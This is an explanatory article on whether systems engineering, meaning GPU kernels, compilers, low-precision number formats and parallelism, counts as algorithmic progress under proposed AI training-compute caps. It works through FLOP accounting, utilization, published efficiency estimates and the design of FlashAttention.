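# Whether GPU kernels, compilers and low-precision training count as algorithmic progress

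## Training runs, training caps and restrictions on research

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in the methods for building and running models, rather than in the number or speed of chips. Systems work is the engineering that makes training faster or cheaper on existing chips. It covers the small programs that run on the chips (kernels), the compilers that produce them, the number formats used for the arithmetic, and the division of a training run among many machines. People disagree about whether systems work counts as algorithmic progress. The disagreement has begun to matter for law because several proposals for slowing or halting AI development would both cap the size of training runs and restrict research into better training methods.

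### What a training run does

A language model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, nearly all of which are stored in matrices. Text goes in as tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. The model multiplies these lists by one matrix after another and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the model's average error at this prediction. After each batch of text, a backward pass computes a gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The training program then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

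Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which makes it easy to count. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass costs twice as much, for a reason that Jacob Austin and colleagues derive in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind (2025). Every matrix multiplication on the way forward requires two of the same size on the way back. One gives the gradient for the matrix itself. The other gives the gradient for the matrix's inputs, and the preceding layer needs that result to compute its own gradients. So training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token:

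operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule of 6 operations per parameter per training token goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses the same count. Researchers still use it, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) calls the split of 2 forward and 4 backward operations "the usual convention". The European Commission also uses the rule in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI. A worked example from the guidelines, which appears in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The guidelines give its training compute as 7.5 × 10²² operations, which matches 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion.

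The rule is an approximation that omits most of the arithmetic of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the same text. By the textbook's estimate, the ratio of attention's arithmetic to the rest is roughly T/8D, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the width of the model. In a model 8,000 numbers wide, attention therefore takes as much arithmetic as everything else only when the text reaches about 64,000 tokens. In small models, attention's share can be large even for short texts. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, engineers count only the parameters that a token activates.

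### Peak rate and utilization

Chip makers publish a peak rate for each chip, the number of operations it could do per second if its arithmetic units were always busy. For NVIDIA's H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, the peak is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, mostly because data reach the arithmetic units too slowly.

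Memory is one reason chips run below their peak rate. A chip has to fetch two numbers before it can multiply them, and an H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. Dividing its peak arithmetic rate by this memory rate shows that it must do around 300 operations per byte fetched to keep its arithmetic units busy. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* works through two cases. Multiplying two lists of 16-bit numbers together and summing the result takes about half an operation per byte, far below 300. A large matrix multiplication uses each number many times, and its operations per byte roughly equal the number of tokens the chip processes together, so a batch of about 300 tokens is enough. Training therefore combines large multiplications that can run near the peak rate with many small steps that are limited by memory.

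The second cause of delay is communication between chips. When two chips share one multiplication, each does half the arithmetic, but they must then exchange partial results over a network that is far slower than memory. In the textbook's example, with two of Google's AI chips, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic unless the matrices are more than about 8,755 numbers wide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts communication at 10 to 15% of overhead on 64 GPUs under one common scheme, and idle time at 15 to 25% when engineers split a model's layers into four successive stages. Placing a job carelessly across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower.

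Utilization puts all of this into one number, the share of the peak rate that a run achieves on the operations the model needs. Engineers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, and the usual measure doesn't count the repeated arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that the hardware's own activity reading can stay high while utilization drops, because the chip is busy moving data.

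The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for utilization above 40%, but some current runs are far below that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on NVIDIA's B300 chips, after optimization, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. Doubling utilization would halve the chip time needed for the same training run, so systems engineers could still save a lot of it.

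### The four kinds of systems work

A kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a calculation on a GPU. Good kernels fetch the next data while the arithmetic on the current data is still running. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that this overlap can hide most of the time spent reading memory. Good kernels can also fuse several steps into one, so that intermediate results aren't written to memory and read back. Fusing the loss calculation this way raised utilization in the training software that *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes.

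A compiler turns a model's code into instructions for a particular chip and rearranges them to run faster. It performs many of the same fusions and reorderings as a kernel engineer, but automatically and across the whole program.

Number formats set how many bits the chip uses for each number: 16 in FP16 and BF16, 8 in FP8, and 4 in FP4. Shorter numbers need less memory traffic, and chips can multiply them faster, with peak 8-bit throughput about twice that of 16-bit. They are also less precise, so using them slightly changes the calculation.

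Parallelism is how engineers divide a training run among many chips. They can give each chip different text, different layers or different slices of the same matrix, and the choice affects how the chips communicate and when they are idle.

### From operations to money

Two lines of arithmetic connect all these quantities:

chip time = operations ÷ (peak rate × utilization)

cost = chip time × price

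Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10²³ operations by the rule of 6. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second (an H100, rounded up), runs at 40% utilization and costs $2 per hour, a price chosen only for easy arithmetic. Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the run needs 900 million chip-seconds, or 250,000 chip-hours. That takes a little over ten days on 1,000 chips and costs $500,000.

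| Change to the run | Operations | Peak rate (per second) | Utilization | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 × 10²³ | 10¹⁵ | 40% | 250,000 | $500,000 |
| Better kernels, compiler or parallelism | 3.6 × 10²³ | 10¹⁵ | 50% | 200,000 | $400,000 |
| 8-bit numbers | 3.6 × 10²³ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 30% | 167,000 | $333,000 |
| A learning method that needs a third fewer operations | 2.4 × 10²³ | 10¹⁵ | 40% | 167,000 | $333,000 |

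Kernels, compilers and parallelism raise utilization, while lower-precision number formats raise the peak rate, though training seldom speeds up by as much as the peak does. The 8-bit row assumes that training goes 50% faster, about the speedup *LLMQ* (2025) found for sufficiently large models when it compared FP8 with BF16. The peak rate doubles, but steps that were waiting for data don't speed up as much, so utilization measured against the new peak falls.

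How a gain is divided between the columns depends partly on the accounting convention. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), for instance, measures throughput against the chip's 16-bit peak even when the chip is multiplying 4-bit numbers. By that convention, the 30% in the table would be 60%. Only the product of the two terms, useful operations per second, has a fixed meaning.

The last two rows of the table cost the same, so a developer has no financial reason to prefer one to the other. But only the last row reduces the number of operations, which is what most proposed caps limit.

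An authority that knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can use the same identity to estimate the number of operations by multiplying chip-hours by peak rate and utilization. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines provide for this hardware-based estimate as well as one based on the model's architecture. In another example that PPC Land reproduces, 370,000 hours on H100s give an estimate of 6.5 × 10²³ operations, which implies a utilization of about 50%. At the Beam run's utilization of 21%, the same hours would have meant less than half as many operations.

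### Why a cap on training comes with limits on research

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recounts that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. A cap on the size of training runs is an obvious tool, but models under the cap would still get better if training methods improved. This is because a model's capabilities depend both on how many operations went into training it and on how well the method used them.

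The most detailed proposal for keeping algorithmic progress from undermining a training cap is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that regards superintelligent AI built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft combines limits on training with limits on research, and each depends on the other. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above a certain number of operations, supervise smaller ones, and keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (16 times the computing capacity of one H100, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) in monitored facilities. The draft would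 also ban some research on algorithms and chips and place other research under monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but defend it with an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability have been falling threefold a year, at which rate ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps both parts and the same reason for them.

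The draft's arithmetic already depends on systems work. To justify the 16-chip threshold, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, the level at which supervision begins. They assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, which they call "realistic but optimistic". With 16-bit numbers and the utilization of the Beam run, the same chips would need about five weeks. The hardware and the number of operations are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from number formats, kernels and other systems engineering.

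Other proposals draw the boundary around research differently or leave it open. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that unilaterally stops either its frontier training runs alone or those runs and all small-scale capabilities research. Irving would let the company define the pause in terms of its own teams, so no general definition is needed while only one company is pausing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's chip time that goes to capabilities research, including experiments to improve algorithms. Larsen and Dean admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

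Kernels, compilers, number formats and parallelism are a major case of this kind. Raising utilization from 40% to 50% doesn't change what a model learns from each operation, but it lets the owner of 1,000 chips do a quarter more training every month. The notes to the MIRI draft would extend the ban to research that makes AIs "more efficient to train", which could mean using fewer operations or less money. When a law or treaty caps training and restricts algorithmic progress, does the restriction cover work that lowers the chip time and cost of a training run but not the number of operations needed to reach a given loss, and should it?

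## Two meanings of algorithmic progress

People who write about algorithmic progress in AI measure it by either the number of operations a method needs to reach a given result or the cost of reaching that result. Better learning methods reduce both. Kernels, compilers, number formats and parallelism lower the cost but leave the number of operations almost unchanged, so they count as algorithmic progress by the second measure but hardly at all by the first.

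### Operation efficiency and cost efficiency

Take an old and a new way of training a model, and fix a result that both must reach, such as a certain loss. The gain in operation efficiency is

operation gain = operations with the old method ÷ operations with the new method

and the gain in cost efficiency is

cost gain = cost with the old method ÷ cost with the new method

The cost can be money, chip time or energy. A gain of 1 means no improvement, and a gain of 2 means that the new method needs half as much. Since chip time equals operations divided by peak rate and utilization, the two gains are linked. If both methods run on the same chips at the same price, then

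cost gain = operation gain × (new peak rate × new utilization) ÷ (old peak rate × old utilization)

Systems work leaves the operation gain at about 1. For the 20-billion-parameter run in the earlier cost example, the three changes score as follows.

| Change to the run | Operation gain | Cost gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better kernels, compiler or parallelism (utilization from 40% to 50%) | 1 | 1.25 |
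| 8-bit numbers | about 1 | 1.5 |
| A learning method that needs a third fewer operations | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The second row includes "about" because numbers with fewer bits round more coarsely, which can leave the loss slightly higher. If the run needed 2% more training to reach the same loss, the operation gain would be 0.98 and the cost gain 1.47. Measured by operations, the switch to 8 bits would be a small step backward, even though it would save almost a third of the money.

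The gain from a new method can also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), therefore defines the operation gain as a function f(C). If the old method reaches a given performance with C operations, the new one reaches it with C ÷ f(C). So if f is 3 at 10²³ operations, the new method needs about 3.3 × 10²². The methods they have in mind differ in the model's architecture, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), the schedule of step sizes, and the division of a budget between parameters and data.

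### Estimates that count operations

In a 2020 analysis for OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown defined algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability. They took the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, and looked for later models that reached it with fewer training operations. AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, and in 2019 EfficientNet matched its accuracy with about 6 × 10¹⁵, a 44-fold reduction.

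Hernandez and Brown considered measuring in dollars instead but decided against it. They wrote that training cost is "less narrowly focused on algorithmic progress" because it also depends on hardware, utilization and cloud infrastructure. So they excluded systems work on purpose, but they still saw value in it and list the ability to train models faster as a separate measure that also speeds up research.

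Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to text. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's loss on standard collections of text, and started from a formula that relates loss to size:

loss = E + A ÷ (effective parameters)ᵅ + B ÷ (effective tokens)ᵝ

E is a floor that no model can get below, and A, B, α and β are constants. Most of the fitted versions leave E out. The effective parameters and tokens are the actual counts multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. If newer models do better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the fitted factors grow faster. Operations are proportional to parameters times tokens, so the growth rate of efficiency per operation is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. By this estimate, the operations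 needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Ho and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress using only each model's parameters, training tokens, loss and date, and a faster kernel changes none of these. Yet their introduction includes FlashAttention, a kernel that calculates attention with much less memory traffic, among its examples of algorithmic improvements. They use the term broadly there, but they measure progress only in the narrow sense.

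Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this estimate implies a 22,000-fold total gain from 2012 to 2023, then tried to trace it to particular inventions. They took a small Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, removed its modern components one at a time, and measured how many more operations it needed to reach the same loss. Most components gave less than a 2-fold gain. The combined changes, including the switch from the older LSTM architecture, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even after adding other improvements from the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

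They argue that most of the missing factor comes from inventions that improve efficiency more in larger runs. In their experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the Transformer to reach an easy loss level and 29 times as many to reach a harder one. They also calculate that a 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and data mattered more in larger runs. Because the training budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, a single old invention could look like steady yearly progress in the data. The measured rate also depends on the starting point, since progress looks exponential against an LSTM but can look close to zero against an early Transformer.

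Gundlach and colleagues tested models of at most 29 million parameters. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), objects that they extrapolate from these models over five orders of magnitude. But Ho accepts that dependence on scale explains part of the trend, and that the 2024 method was wrong to treat all laboratories as equally good at any given date. Correcting for differences between laboratories could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is now a tenfold gain per year, including gains from training after the main run, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho thinks much of that gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. *AI software progress*, a page collecting Epoch AI's work on the subject, also includes data quality and defines the gains as reaching the same capabilities "with less computation".

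These estimates differ by large factors. The disagreement is over how many operations a result takes and why, not over kernels or utilization.

Systems work can enter an operation measure in one way, through the choice of result. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Ho points out that the estimated halving time for image classifiers can change tenfold with the accuracy threshold. The choice of metric matters too. The length of text that language models could handle grew slowly until about 2022, when FlashAttention appeared, and then rose sharply. Researchers who tracked text length would attribute much of the progress to that kernel, while those who tracked loss would see a fairly steady trend.

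### Estimates that count cost

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the broader meaning in his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He calls an improvement a "compute multiplier" if it lets a company get the same result for less. The improvement may be a change in architecture or "simply a way of running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware". In his example, a multiplier of 2 lets a company score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million.

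Amodei guesses that such improvements now amount to about fourfold a year, up from 1.68-fold in a 2020 paper by Amodei's team. The older figure is almost certainly from Hernandez and Brown, whose 44-fold gain over seven years comes to about 1.7-fold a year. It counts only operations, and Amodei notes that it leaves out efficiency and hardware. Part of the rise from 1.68 to 4 may therefore come from the change of definition, and one can't tell from the two numbers alone how much progress sped up.

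Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) opens with the narrow meaning, a fall in the compute required for a given capability, but deliberately goes beyond it. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The catalogue has categories for parallelism and for techniques that lower the time, memory or operations per training step, such as low precision. It includes FlashAttention and ZeRO, which divides a model's stored parameters and gradients among chips so that each needs less memory. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

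Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster methods for doing mathematically equivalent calculations, and engineers can check them in a few training steps rather than a full training run. These methods may still need many chips. Barnett lists ZeRO's operations as negligible but its hardware at 50,000 trillion operations per second, equal to about 50 H100s. FlashAttention is an exception because its original experiments used 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about 15 times as many as Barnett counts for the invention of the Transformer.

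Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on research compute. A cap at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of 8 H100s. The figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so developing these techniques took more compute than they show, but researchers under a cap would have found ways to use less. Limiting the operations available for research would hardly restrict systems work, though limiting the number of chips might.

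The fastest trend is the fall in prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The underlying report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

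This is the price of using a trained model, so it does not directly measure changes in training costs. It also reflects several causes. Chips have become cheaper, models may be smaller or need fewer words to reach an answer, and engineers run them more efficiently. Companies also change their profit margins. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up.

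Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate such causes and found a smaller fall, about 5- to 10-fold a year for the models that offered the most performance for their price. To remove the effect of profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition keeps margins thin. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year. They call this remainder algorithmic progress and describe it as a reduction in the operations needed for a task. But their method doesn't separate fewer operations from better utilization. A kernel that doubled the speed of a model on the same chips would lower its price and count toward the threefold figure. So although they define algorithmic progress as operation efficiency, their figure is closer to cost efficiency with hardware prices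 taken out.

How fast prices fall depends heavily on what is counted as the product. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked the same models from month to month and found that their prices fell only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by about half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models use many more tokens. A regulator cannot determine from any of these price series how much kernels or compilers contributed.

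### The double-counting argument

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that estimates like Amodei's count some improvements twice, and gives two hypothetical examples.

In the first, a company trains at 60% utilization and then doubles its number of chips. The larger cluster has communication problems, and utilization drops to 40% until engineers rewrite the software and get it back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But the company's useful operations per month have only doubled, because utilization ended where it began. An analyst who multiplies the doubled hardware by a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain wrongly gets threefold growth, because this counts the recovery from 40% to 60% but leaves out the earlier fall.

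In the second example, the company buys new chips that can multiply shorter numbers quickly. Its staff adapt the training method and the kernels so that the shorter numbers do little harm, and the price of training falls 1.3-fold. Statistics on chips may already include this gain, since the new chips have a higher peak rate per dollar. If so, an analyst who also counts it as algorithmic progress will report a 1.69-fold saving instead of a 1.3-fold one.

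Byrnes would count both gains as growth in hardware. A commenter on the post supports this with a list of published training runs from 2019 to 2025, in which utilization ranged from 30% to 55% with little sign of a lasting rise. Engineers work hard to keep utilization from falling as chips get faster and clusters get larger. Byrnes thinks this work can't produce an exponential trend of its own, because utilization can't exceed 100% and a number can't be shorter than 1 bit.

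The best reply is that a flat trend can depend on constant work. If nobody had fixed the communication problem in the first example, doubling the chips would have raised the company's useful operations by only a third. The engineers turned that into a doubling, so their work increased useful operations by a factor of 1.5. Byrnes doesn't deny this, and says a summary based on flat utilization would hide a lot of innovation. The double counting is a mistake in adding up a trend, which the analyst can correct by including the fall in utilization as well as the recovery. Finding out what would happen if the engineers had to stop requires comparing the cluster with and without their work, which the trend doesn't show.

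The second example also depends on how the analyst measures hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, measuring performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100's peak rate doubles when the numbers are half as long, so it gets the same score for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. By this measure, support for shorter numbers counts as a hardware gain only if the chip also handles more bits per second. If the analyst also followed Byrnes and excluded the saving from software progress, neither the hardware estimate nor the software estimate would include it.

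Another commenter on Byrnes's post points out that software needs some re-optimization for every new chip, partly to use the chip's new features, so hardware progress and software progress are hard to separate. A chip's fast 8-bit arithmetic saves nothing until somebody makes training work in 8 bits, and that training method saves little on a chip without fast 8-bit arithmetic. Any division of the credit between them is therefore partly a convention. Byrnes's convention is safer for forecasts that multiply a hardware trend by a software trend, but it is a poor guide to whether restricting systems work would slow anyone down.

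### Nominal and executed operations

There are two ways to count the number of operations. The nominal count is calculated from the size of the model and its data, using the rule of 6. The executed count is the arithmetic that the chips perform. The two are usually close, but the executed count falls below the nominal count when engineers find a way to do the same multiplication with less arithmetic.

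The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² entries in the result needs n multiplications and nearly as many additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, though it needs some extra additions. The method also works when the four entries are large blocks of numbers. Splitting a big matrix into four blocks then saves about an eighth of the arithmetic, since adding blocks takes far fewer operations than multiplying them. Splitting three times in all leaves about (7/8)³, or 67%, of the original arithmetic.

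Suppose engineers used three rounds of this method for every multiplication in the 20-billion-parameter run. The chips would execute about 2.4 × 10²³ operations instead of 3.6 × 10²³. If arithmetic were exact, every update and the final model would be unchanged. On real chips, rounding would differ, and the extra additions would increase memory traffic, so training time would fall by a smaller proportion than the operation count. The nominal count would stay at 3.6 × 10²³ because the model would still have 20 billion parameters and train on 3 trillion tokens.

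Strassen's method therefore has an operation gain of 1 by the nominal count and 1.5 by the executed count. It is systems work under the nominal count, like a better kernel. Under the executed count, it is as much an algorithmic advance as the learning method in the table that needs a third fewer operations, even though it doesn't help the model learn more from each token.

Symmetry gives a simpler case. When a matrix is multiplied by its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), the entry in row 2, column 5 of the result always equals the entry in row 5, column 2, so a program can calculate one and copy the other. For a result with 1,000 rows and columns, it calculates 500,500 entries instead of a million, which saves almost half the arithmetic. Some optimizers form such products at every training step. The nominal count doesn't change here either, and the rule of 6 leaves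 out the optimizer's arithmetic altogether.

Ho and colleagues work from parameters and tokens, so their estimate is nominal and would not reflect either trick. A count of the operations the chips executed would reflect both. Byrnes's ceiling also depends on which operations are counted, because the 100% limit on utilization holds only for executed operations. If chips ran Strassen's method at 80% of their peak rate, utilization by the nominal count would be 80% ÷ 0.67, or about 119%.

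The nominal count is the better measure of how well a method learns, because it changes only when the model or the amount of training changes. The executed count also changes with ordinary memory management. When engineers recalculate the whole forward pass to save memory, the arithmetic rises from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. If they later free enough memory to stop doing this, the executed count falls by a quarter, which looks like a substantial algorithmic advance. But FlashAttention, which is faster than the method it replaced, looks slightly worse by the executed count because it repeats some arithmetic to avoid memory traffic.

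## Kernels and compilers that run the same calculation faster

A better kernel or compiler is supposed to make training faster and leave everything else the same. Two training runs can be the same in four senses, and changing the kernel can keep them the same in one sense but not in another.

| Sense | What matches | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Every number in the two trained models | Compare the files |
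| Mathematically equivalent | The results, if arithmetic were exact | Algebra |
| Equal loss | The loss after the same amount of training on the same data, within the variation between repeated runs | Train several times with each version |
| Equal behavior | What the finished models do | Test both models on many tasks |

Mathematically equivalent calculations rarely produce identical bits, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. The 16-bit format BF16 keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 rounds down to 256 each time. Adding the two ones first gives 258. A GPU often adds partial results in whatever order they arrive, so even the same program can produce slightly different gradients when it runs twice. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and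 colleagues, 2026) describes an attention kernel that works this way by default, with a slightly slower mode that fixes the order for engineers who need reproducible runs.

If two models have identical bits, they also have equal loss and behavior. Mathematical equivalence doesn't guarantee either, because rounding errors can accumulate over a long training run. Models with equal loss can also behave differently, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. One model could be better at French and the other at programming, yet both could have the same average.

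### How FlashAttention works

The best-known example of a faster kernel is FlashAttention. In attention, each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The model multiplies each token's query by every token's key, which gives one score per pair of tokens. A step called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that token, so that each token has a row of positive weights adding up to 1. The token's output is the average of all the values, using these weights. If Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values, then apart from a fixed scaling of the scores:

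S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

For a text of N tokens, the tables S and P have N² entries each. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) timed attention for a version of GPT-2 on 64 texts of 1,024 tokens, with 16 attention calculations in parallel per text. That makes 1,024 tables of about a million scores each, or about 2 GB at two bytes per score. The standard program writes S to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to calculate P, writes P, and reads that back to calculate O. The main memory of the A100 GPU they used can move 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second. On-chip memory is about ten times as fast, but each of the chip's 108 processors has only 192 KB of it, too little for even one table.

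FlashAttention never writes the tables to main memory. It splits Q, K and V into blocks that fit on the chip, calculates the scores for one pair of blocks, uses them and discards them. This is called tiling. Softmax makes tiling difficult because each weight depends on the total for its whole row, and the kernel has processed only part of the row. To prevent overflow, programs also subtract the row's largest score from every score before taking exponentials, and the kernel can't determine the largest score yet either.

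The solution is a running softmax. For each token the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), the total of the weights so far (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values so far (o). When a new block arrives with scores s and values v, it updates all three:

m′ = max(m, largest s in the block)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + sum of e^(s − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) × o + sum of e^(s − m′) × v

The factor e^(m − m′) shrinks the old totals to what they would have been if the kernel had used the new maximum from the start. After the last block, the output is o ÷ ℓ.

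Suppose a token has scores 1, 0, 3 and 2 with four other tokens, whose values are the single numbers 4, 8, 7 and 6. This example uses powers of 2 instead of powers of e to keep the numbers simple. The kernel processes the scores two at a time.

| Step | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block (scores 1 and 0) | 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Rescale for the new maximum, by 2^(1 − 3) = ¼ | 3 | 0.375 | 2 |
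| Add the second block (scores 3 and 2) | 3 | 0.375 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.875 | 2 + 7 + 3 = 12 |

The output is 12 ÷ 1.875 = 6.4. Calculating the whole row at once, with weights of ¼, ⅛, 1 and ½ before division, also gives 6.4.

The backward pass needs the weights again. The standard program has kept them in main memory. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the softmax totals, and recalculates each block of weights on the chip when it needs them. Recalculation usually saves memory at the expense of speed, but here it's faster, because the arithmetic takes less time than fetching the stored table would. Dao and colleagues measured the forward and backward passes together:

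| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The new kernel did 13% more arithmetic in less than a fifth of the time. Dao and colleagues also proved that, ignoring constant factors, its memory traffic grows as N²d²/M, where N is the length of the text, d is the length of each query and M is the size of on-chip memory. The standard program's traffic grows as N² for long texts, so the saving is large on real chips, where d² is many times smaller than M. They also proved that no exact method can reduce the traffic further, by more than a constant factor, for every size of on-chip memory.

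Before FlashAttention, many researchers tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations. Some of these methods hardly ran faster, because they did not reduce memory traffic. On a set of tests with long inputs, an approximate method called Reformer trained 1.3 times as fast as a standard Transformer and scored 57.6 on average, against the Transformer's 59.3. FlashAttention uses more operations than the approximations, but it trained 2.4 times as fast as the standard Transformer and scored 59.8. Scores on these tests depend a lot on tuning, so the differences in accuracy matter less than the differences in speed.

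Full training runs provide evidence that faster kernels reach the same loss. On eight A100s, the small GPT-2 took 9.5 days to train with Hugging Face's software, 4.7 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. All three reached a perplexity of 18.2 (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). The next size up took 21 days with Hugging Face and 6.9 with FlashAttention, reaching perplexities of 14.2 and 14.3 respectively. The loss curves during training also matched.

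### Each generation of chips needs new kernels

Dao and colleagues warned that their kernel might not transfer to other GPUs, and each later version of FlashAttention has involved a redesign. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that version 2 divided the work better among the chip's processors. Version 3 was for NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, which can fetch data and multiply matrices at the same time. *Sim-FA* (2026) describes how version 3 assigns some groups of threads to fetch data and others to calculate, so that softmax for one block overlaps with matrix multiplication for another. The engineers chose the block sizes by measuring which ran fastest.

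Zadouri and colleagues explain why the next generation, Blackwell, needed a fourth version. Each processor on a Hopper chip does 4,096 matrix operations and 16 exponentials per clock cycle. On a B200, the first Blackwell data-center chip, each processor does 8,192 matrix operations but still only 16 exponentials. For a block of 256 queries and 128 keys, each a list of 128 numbers, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 2,048 cycles on the B200. By the same formula, the multiplications would take 4,096 cycles on Hopper, long enough for the exponentials to finish in the meantime. Blackwell also can't run Hopper's matrix instructions, so some old code wouldn't run on it.

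Version 4 therefore reduces the work around the matrix multiplications. It now rescales the running softmax's totals only when the maximum has risen enough to shrink them more than 256-fold. The final division corrects for the skipped steps, so the result is mathematically the same. The kernel also moves 10 to 25% of the exponentials to the chip's general arithmetic units, which approximate them with a polynomial. With these and other changes, it reaches 71% of the B200's peak rate and runs up to 1.3 times as fast as attention in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library.

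The cubic polynomial doesn't meet a strict definition of equivalence because it only approximates the exponential function, so the results would differ slightly even in exact arithmetic. Its largest relative error is about 600 times that of the chip's exponential unit. But the kernel then rounds the result to BF16, which introduces an error more than 40 times larger than the polynomial's, so the final numbers are nearly indistinguishable. The chip's exponential unit is also an approximation, so a rule that required exact mathematical equivalence would exclude ordinary kernels too, and any workable rule has to allow some tolerance.

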